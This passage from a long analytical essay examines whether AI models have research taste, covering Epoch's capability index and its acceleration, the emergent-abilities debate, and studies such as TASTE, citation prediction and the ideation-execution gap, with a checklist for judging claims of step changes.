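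Filling in missing scores may also exaggerate the common factor. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models before running its component analysis. This probably makes the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

Even a correlation that survived these corrections would have two possible explanations, which Epoch's essay on Claudiness calls the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets improvements everywhere. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Customers want all of them, though, so developers do all the work, and benchmark scores rise together in almost the same way as in the deep world.

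The difference matters a lot for taste. In the deep world, a model's choice of experiments should improve as a by-product of better mathematics and programming, whereas in the contingent world it will improve only if developers find a way to train it, and nobody has a clean reward for that. The essay treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, though they might do so even if skills transferred well.

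Benchmarks barely test taste. Most of those in the ECI have answers that a program can check, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The ECI also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out leaderboards that rank models by people's preferences between two outputs. Such leaderboards, including WebDev Arena, where people compare websites that models have built, provide some of the evidence that comes closest to taste.

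Benchmarks also don't measure initiative, because they give the model a task instead of testing what it would do unasked.

To help distinguish the two worlds, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers haven't trained for, and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. It is hard to know what counts as unusual when developers don't disclose their training data. A good test of research taste might qualify until developers start training on such tests. A strong correlation between its scores and the ECI among models of similar age would favor the deep explanation.

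### How fast general capability is rising

The highest ECI of any released model has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models without setting the bend's date in advance, and the fit placed it in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates the pace at about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it.

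When Ho and colleagues ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38 percent of the time on average. At the bend in the real data, the slope increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they required for a detection. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that then need other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a bend and an exponential, to earlier data and measured how well each predicted later data, with the next six months as the main test. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics scores), a single straight line did badly. A pair of lines worked best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning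 models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The earliest of them, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the April bend. The bend and the releases may still reflect the same event, because a connected line with one bend has to start climbing before a sudden jump to meet it, and so tends to place the bend too early.

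A later Epoch AI analysis, with data from September 1, 2026, estimates growth of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The 6 is lower than the earlier 8 partly because this analysis divides models by type rather than date. It also leaves out pre-2023 models, for which Epoch's estimates are very uncertain.

A fourth measure in the April report, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained for such conditions, which could explain the result, or the data may not go back far enough to show a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training can use automatic checks. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The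 acceleration is therefore best documented in the areas furthest from taste.

Some people doubt that "accelerated" has a clear meaning here. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the speed of progress is only meaningful if equal distances on the scale stand for equal amounts of capability. A scale that only ranks models isn't enough. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, but it also notes that at the index's launch, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, gaining 15 points every year would multiply the time horizon by about eight each year, so the same progress would be a straight line on the ECI and an ever steeper curve on the time horizon.

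Reasoning models score higher on the scale than the models before them, so their faster improvement could result from how far apart the scale places strong models. That spacing is less likely to explain the jump in scores, because stretching the scale doesn't change which model reached a given level first. In September 2024, o1-mini reached about the level that GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, reached five months later.

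### Three different events

People use "step change" to mean at least three things: a break in the general trend, a leap in one ability, or crossing a threshold for practical use. Each needs different evidence, and only the first two require progress to depart from its earlier course.

A break in the general trend means that models start improving faster in all areas. The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate so far, and there may be a newer one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record with an ECI of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169.

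In September, Epoch forecast a trend line that reached about 168 in the week of the release, with a 90 percent prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the interval. Astra had also scored above the line in September, but well within its interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score "just one data point", which seems right, because even if the trend had not changed, about one record-setting model in twenty would land above the interval.

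Epoch also changed its estimation method between the forecast and the result. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

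But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. A logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless it were clipped to just below 100 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, counting a perfect score as 99.9 percent rather than 99 percent raises the implied capability by 11.6 points. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but the best models have the most near-perfect scores.

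A model makes a leap in one ability when it does much better at one kind of task than its general capability predicts. The ECI equation gives that prediction and lets us express the size of the leap in ECI points, which depends on the slope as well as the gain in score. Suppose the equation predicts that a new model will score 40 percent on a test of research taste, and the model scores 70. If the slope is 0.2, a typical model would need 6.3 more ECI points to score that high, which is about five months of progress at 15 points a year. If the slope is 0.6, the same gain equals 2.1 points, or less than two months of progress.

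Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model's mathematics index is 160 and its general ECI is 155, it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. There is no such index for taste. Building one would require several tests of taste that many models had taken, because Epoch requires at least two benchmarks in a domain.

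A model's general score can also rise without the model becoming more useful. *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than earlier models but a step back in many forms of usefulness. This is one user's impression of qualities that benchmarks rarely measure.

### How steady progress produces sudden changes

People can suddenly start relying on a model even when its ability improves steadily. A laboratory whose staff choose its experiments may hand the choice to a model soon after the model's picks become slightly better than theirs. The laboratory would then go from never using the model's choices to using them all the time, even if the model had improved by the same small amount every month for years.

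Benchmark scores can also seem to jump suddenly while general capability rises at a steady rate. In the ECI equation, scores go from 10 percent to 90 percent when capability rises by 4.4 / α points, where α is the benchmark's slope, because the logistic function needs its input to rise by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4. At 15 points a year, this takes about 18 months on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 (22 points) and about 6 months on one with a slope of 0.6 (7.3 points). Someone who checks the steeper benchmark twice a year can therefore see scores go from about 10 percent to about 90 percent between one check and the next.

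Long tasks magnify small improvements even more. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 percent then raises its success rate on the whole task from about 0.5 percent (0.9^50) to about 60 percent (0.99^50).

The two calculations can be combined. If reliability on a single step follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.2, and the ECI rises by 15 points a year, this is what happens over ten months:

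| Months | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 4% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 13% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 29% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 47% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 64% |

Someone who wanted the whole task done would find the model useless in January and doing most of the work by November, even if tests of single steps showed that it was already good and became only slightly better.

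Real tasks are more forgiving, since a system can notice a mistake and repair it. But something similar should apply to work that depends on judgment. If a research project needs ten sound decisions in a row about what to try next, a model that decides well 80 percent of the time would get through 11 percent of such projects without a bad decision, and one that decides well 95 percent of the time would get through 60 percent. A moderate gain in taste could therefore look like the sudden arrival of agency, because the model could work alone for much longer before somebody had to redirect it.

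### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about the difference between sudden and gradual improvement. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of the network) did far better.

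If abilities appear suddenly like this, taste could too. Models might show no judgment about research for years before a new one shows a lot of it.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness comes from the scoring. Tests of arithmetic usually give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 3 to 59 percent, for the same reason as in the 50-step task. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Attempts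 to reproduce the experiment with handwritten digits showed the same contrast between pass-or-fail scores and partial credit.

Later work supports the critics in part. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the common factor instead of model size, and that results from weaker models are enough to predict the curve. A steep curve can look like a jump when there are few models on the plot. With a slope of 0.6, a model 5 ECI points below a benchmark's difficulty would score about 5 percent, and a model 5 points above it would score about 95 percent.

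But scoring does not seem to explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even with scores that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training models on the task itself shifted this threshold, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and used the shift to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training.

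According to *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models, which have only been through pretraining, as a way to track progress over time. Perplexity is a version of the same loss. It is useful because it changes gradually and doesn't depend on any benchmark's scoring rule. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and we couldn't use a steady fall in perplexity to predict when the model will start choosing experiments well.

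The dispute suggests two precautions when judging progress in taste. A long record of failure on pass-or-fail tests is weak evidence that nothing is improving, because those tests hide slow progress that a score with partial credit should reveal. A sudden success on a pass-or-fail test is also weak evidence of a leap, unless partial-credit scores rose faster than usual too. The success still matters just as much to people who needed the whole task done.

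### A checklist for claims about taste and agency

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has made a step change in research taste. Before accepting the claim, we should ask for four things:

1. Did somebody fix the trend beforehand? The tester should give the test to a good number of older models, fit their scores against their ECI, and publish the range expected for the next model before testing it. A score above that range suggests a leap in taste itself. If the score is within the range but the model's ECI is far ahead of schedule, the whole trend may have broken, and taste has come along with it. The tester should also disclose how many abilities they examined. Among twenty unrelated ones, about one will fall outside a 95 percent range by luck.

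2. How large are the error bars? If a test has 200 pairs of research ideas and a model picks the better one in 60 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. For two models tested on separate sets of that size, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. To detect a gain of 5 points, the tester would need nearly 800 pairs for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models judge the same pairs. Where the answer key comes from experts who disagree with each other, there is further uncertainty that a larger number of pairs won't remove.

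3. Did the old and new models use the same harness? A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a better one can raise the score of an unchanged model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar games, the same model has scored very differently with two harnesses. The older models should therefore get the new harness too, along with the same amount of test-time compute. This is especially important for agency, because a harness that tells the model to look for problems and fix them has supplied part of the initiative that the test is supposed to measure.

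4. How well do people do on the same test? A rise from 52 to 60 percent means one thing if experienced researchers score 58 and another if they score 85. The ECI can't supply this comparison, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models, so people and models don't find the same benchmarks difficult. The people should be good at the work in question, and they should have the same information as the model and enough time to use it. For a claim that a model has surpassed them, the test should also be an outcome measure rather than an expert-agreement measure.

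## Experiments on judging research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell strong AI safety research proposals from weak ones. Experienced researchers judged a set of proposals, and 19 models then predicted which ones the researchers preferred. Because TASTE measures agreement with experts, it can't show that a model surpasses them.

### How the researchers judged the proposals

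Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by Opus 4.6, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four judges for each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and said how confident they were. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about four minutes per proposal, and could change their scores.

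Before the discussions, when two researchers each had a preference between two proposals, they chose the same one only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The individual judgments may still have been informative. If one proposal really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53 percent then implies that each is right about 62 percent of the time.

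The discussion transcripts contained 129 disagreements. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, which an experiment might settle. In 21 percent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of execution, which no experiment could settle.

Discussion alone didn't make the researchers agree more. Agreement was 49 percent after discussion, but 68 percent for judgments that a researcher then held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only those judgments, and only pairs where the researcher's two scores differed by at least 2 points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. In 77 percent of these, other researchers who hadn't discussed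 the proposals with the first researcher shared that researcher's preference.

So the 77 percent is the human score on pairs where somebody was confident and saw a large difference. A fellowship program choosing among several decent proposals has to judge smaller differences, and the same researchers might do little better on those than they did at first. The formula above implies that each researcher is right about 87 percent of the time on the filtered pairs. A model with perfect judgment would then also score about 87 percent.

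Agreement varies somewhat depending on which pairs are counted. It was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70 percent without the four most frequent proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model can predict one person's preferences.

### How the models scored

Scores ranged from 41 to 60 percent. These are some of them, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

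| Model | Released | Accuracy on TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95 percent of guessers would score between 40 and 60 percent, and Fable 5, the best of 19 models, is at the upper edge of that range. If 19 people guessed independently, the best would score about 60 percent on average and the worst about 40. The models' scores span almost exactly the same range, so the ranking is very weak evidence that some models judge research ideas better than others.

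The gap between models and researchers is better established. Fable 5 scored 17 points below the researchers, which is about two and a half times the standard error of that difference. The true uncertainty is larger than this standard error, because the same proposals appear in many pairs.

Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its accuracy when comparing proposals rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at the maximum, and its accuracy when scoring them one at a time rose from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved with effort in both formats. Instructions also mattered, since Fable 5 scored only 46 percent without the grading guide the researchers had used, even at maximum effort.

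Errors in the researchers' preferences explain little of the models' poor performance. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores agreed with the first researcher's preference, Fable 5 scored 64 percent and Kimi K3 only 57 percent.

One of two weaknesses Baig and colleagues found in the models is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for Fable 5. The models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worst (a correlation of −0.46), even though the test averages over both orders.

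The models also pay too much attention to the question that prompted a proposal. The grading guide said that all the proposals answered their questions well enough, so judges should look at the merits of the idea. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations rested mainly on which answered it better, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs with different questions and 31 percent of the 18 pairs with the same one. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. That is only about three more correct answers per model, but it is consistent with the explanations.

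Models may also recognize qualities that researchers value without giving them the same weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences. But the models' own preferences had little to do with novelty. They mostly followed the models' judgments of importance, which hardly predicted what the researchers liked. Better instructions or a little training might correct this without making the models more capable in general.

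### Whether stronger models judge better

If taste rises with general capability, models with a higher ECI should do better on TASTE. Baig and colleagues don't compare ECI with TASTE scores, but their results show no sign of a relation. They note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for agents.

Release date is a rough substitute for the ECI. At 14 or 15 points a year, the highest ECI would have risen by about 11 points between the first and last of the 19 models' releases. Release date has almost no correlation with accuracy on TASTE (0.02). Haiku 4.5, a small model and the oldest of the group, did better than Opus 5, though Haiku's score fell to about 40 percent without the four most frequent proposals.

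This is weak evidence against a relation, because random error could explain nearly all the differences between the scores. Halving the error would take about 370 pairs.

A larger test of a related skill does show a trend. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests of reasoning about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can easily settle, such as those in philosophy or in planning for future AI. The first test makes up 60 percent of the index and uses 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). A model scores well if it rates the arguments as the experts did. The other two tests make up 20 percent each. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has multiple-choice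 questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice.

A score of zero on the index is equivalent to random guessing. The best possible score is about 91 rather than 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. It got 51 percent on TASTE.

The index has far more items than TASTE, so it can detect differences that TASTE would miss. The tasks also differ, because a reader can often find the flaw in an argument by thinking about it, while the value of a research proposal depends partly on how the experiments would turn out. Agreement with the experts largely means agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. Still, the trend suggests that newer models can get better at making judgments that can't be checked mechanically. This skill seems only loosely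 related to general capability, since Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks but not on this one.

### Predicting which idea will win

Neither test can show whether a proposal would have worked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead checked predictions against experimental results. They described pairs of methods that had been compared in a published paper, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They left out the results and asked which method had performed better on more of that paper's benchmarks.

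They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than GPT-4.1's training data. It chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45 to 54 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. If so, general capability helped the model learn from the fine-tuning, though capability alone wasn't enough to judge the pairs well.

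Human experts found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Counting only the researcher who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raises the human score to 60 percent.

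The system's lead over the majority is seven pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the lead could be partly luck. The experts also agreed little with one another. On average they sided with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if five people each tossed a coin.

Papers usually report comparisons that their own method won, so a system could do well on this test by learning to spot that method instead of judging the ideas. Wen and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study, and it was right 63.6 percent of the time. This set is small, but it avoids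 the bias toward successful published methods.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026) that a much smaller model could learn a similar task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from 20 to 77 percent. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, got 61 percent.

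The small fine-tuned model's advantage disappeared outside its own field. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, it got 46 percent right, the same as GPT-5. Versions trained by reinforcement learning reached up to 49 percent. The original test drew its ideas from the same leaderboards and years as the training pairs, so the model may have learned which kinds of method did well there. But the best version got 67 percent on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected, so some of what it learned carried over.

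Rewarding correct predictions didn't reliably produce good reasoning. Mule and colleagues found that one of their models stopped giving reasons partway through training. When they penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before making its choice. A model like this could help sort ideas, but a researcher couldn't learn much from its explanations.

Both tests measure the ability to predict which idea will get the better result. That is only part of deciding which experiment is worth running, because a researcher also wants to know which result would be useful to other people.

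### Predicting citations

Citations are some evidence of usefulness, because researchers often cite work that they build on. *TastyBench*, published in December 2025, tested whether models could predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. The models chose between pairs of short summaries, and these choices produced a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly.

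The test's creators concluded that these models don't have superhuman research taste. But no people took the test, so it doesn't show that the models were worse than researchers. The test was also hard to do well on, because all the papers came from one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations. With only 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citations at a much larger scale. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They matched the papers in each pair by field and date, so that one wouldn't have more citations just because it was older. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose one paper. It got a reward of 1 if it chose the paper with more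 citations and 0 otherwise.

Both size and training improved accuracy. These are the results for one family of models, Qwen2.5, on 1,000 test pairs:

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |

A model had to choose correctly in both orders to get credit, so guessing independently in each order would score 25 percent. The smallest model's 5.3 percent means it nearly always chose by position. Part of the improvement in the middle column therefore comes from larger models being less swayed by order. In the last column, each increase in size brings a smaller gain than the one before.

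The best judge that Tong and colleagues trained, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent without this training. But the test papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4's pretraining data may have included many of them, as well as later papers that cited them. This weakens what would otherwise be strong support for the view that taste comes with general capability.

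Tong and colleagues dealt with this problem for their own models by testing on papers from 2025. Training raised the best judge's score from 71.7 to 83.1 percent, and the gains persisted on papers published after the original models came out. Some of the skill also transferred to new fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 percent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 percent in mathematics. Training on all fields raised the physics score to 81.2 percent, so a good deal of what the judge learned was specific to each field.

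Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. As in Motwani and colleagues' training on short stories, an idea's reward was the share of the model's other ideas that the judge ranked below it. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. The figure was 73 percent when the judge used in training had not itself been trained on citations, so the citation data account for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the three models might make the same mistakes as the judge.

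### What citations reward besides quality

A paper can gain citations because its topic is fashionable, its authors are famous, or it offers a dataset that many people need. An excellent paper on a neglected question may get few, or get them only years later. In one example, the trained judge correctly chose a paper on a training method over one on generating training data, based on how broadly each topic applied and how fast each part of the field was moving. Those are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they are weak evidence of whether either paper was sound.

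Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest shortcuts the judge could use to pick the better paper. In one test, they used pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and in another they paired papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned more than which names and topics are popular.

They also tested the best judge on two other signals. It correctly predicted which of two papers got more attention online in 86 percent of cases, which suggests that it learned what attracts attention. It also predicted which paper got higher scores from the reviewers of a machine-learning conference in 88 percent of cases, which suggests that it learned something about quality as reviewers see it.

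Another problem with using abstracts is that they usually report what the researchers found, so the judge could see that an experiment had succeeded. The descriptions in TASTE and in the tests by Wen and Mule contained no results.

### Why trained systems do well and untrained models do badly

The experiments appear to contradict each other. After training, small models predict results and citations with about 80 percent accuracy, but the strongest general models do only slightly better than chance at predicting what safety researchers prefer.

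Part of the contradiction comes from the scoring. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the leaderboard pairs, where GPT-5 got 61 percent, and 50 percent on TASTE, where Fable 5 got 60 percent. The strict rule also affects Wen and colleagues' claim that untrained models do no better than guessing. A model that got 52 of 100 pairs right and changed its answer with the order on another 30 would score 52 percent under that rule, but it would be right on 52 of the 70 pairs where its answer stayed the same, or 74 percent.

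What the models were comparing probably matters more than whether they were predicting outcomes or experts' opinions. Conference reviewers' scores are experts' opinions too, and the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters predicted them 77 percent of the time before any training on citations. The conference papers came from many authors and had results in their abstracts. All the proposals in TASTE came from Opus 4.6, which had also helped to discard the ones it rated as weak. That may have removed many of the differences that a model can detect, leaving those that only the researchers noticed.

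The trained models also had thousands of examples to learn from. TASTE has far too few to train a model that way, but Baig and colleagues tried showing the models they tested some of the researchers' scores and comments. Together with the grading guide, these examples raised Kimi K3 from 59 to 66 percent but lowered Opus 5 from 51 to 41 percent. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

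Examples may help more when they record what happened in experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how well proposed changes to an AI system would work, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments from nine research settings. Adding knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or increasing reasoning effort. When the models guided a series of experiments with a fixed budget, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger with knowledge from the same setting and 11.6 percent larger with knowledge from other settings.

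These results fit the view that taste is built up by seeing experiments, though the benefit from other settings suggests that some of it is more general. They also suggest that a developer that kept good records of its own research could improve a model's choice of experiments without waiting for a more capable model.

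## Experiments on proposing and choosing research

The tests of judgment used ideas that somebody else had written. A researcher starts without a list, so she has to think of ideas before she can choose among them. She can fail by never thinking of a good experiment, or by thinking of one and not choosing it.

A good proposal is not by itself a sign of good taste, because a system with poor judgment can compensate by generating more ideas. Suppose a system generates n ideas whose quality is normally distributed, and its ratings of them have a correlation of r with their true quality. On average, the idea it rates highest will be r × m(n) standard deviations better than a typical idea, where m(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n ideas is above the average (about 1.5 for 10 ideas and 2.7 for 200). A system with r = 0.3 and 200 ideas gains 0.8 standard deviations, about as much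 as the 0.9 gained by one with r = 0.6 and only 10 ideas.

Proposals are also harder to score, because nobody can write an answer key in advance. Testers have asked experts to rate the proposals, compared the proposals with what other researchers went on to do, or had someone carry them out. These methods can give quite different results.

### The same ideas before and after execution

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) relied on expert ratings in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, coding and mathematics. For each topic, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up earlier papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. A perfect judge choosing from 4,000 independent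 ideas would pick one about 3.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 when choosing from 200, so repetition removed much of the benefit of writing so many.

A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

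Another group of proposals helps separate the agent's skill at inventing ideas from its skill at choosing them. One of the study's authors hand-picked the ideas he thought best from the agent's pool, and only 17 of them were among the agent's own 49 picks. His selection scored 5.34 overall, about half a point more than the agent's. That difference is only around two standard errors, and he knew the study's criteria well, but it suggests that the agent had written better ideas than the ones it chose.

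The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most writers thought of theirs on the spot and spent five or six hours on it. On average, writers placed their idea in the top 43 percent of their past ideas, close to the middle. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When half of them sorted ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

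In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the agent. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Four or five new reviewers scored each paper without knowing where the idea came from.

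| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also finished with higher scores on every measure, but that advantage is less certain. None of the final differences is statistically significant when each project's reviews are averaged into one score. Most are significant when all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't independent, because reviews of the same project all depend on how that project turned out.

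Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. In six AI projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human participants. No human project needed this change, but leaving out those six didn't affect the result. The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, they often assumed the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run.

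The agent's selection method may have made this worse. It chose each idea from a large pool by how good the description sounded, which favors ideas that sound better than they are.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models propose research. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date. On most measures, scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards, and AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting once carried out. This is also a reason for caution about TASTE, since nobody had carried out its proposals.

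### Proposing small experiments and ranking them

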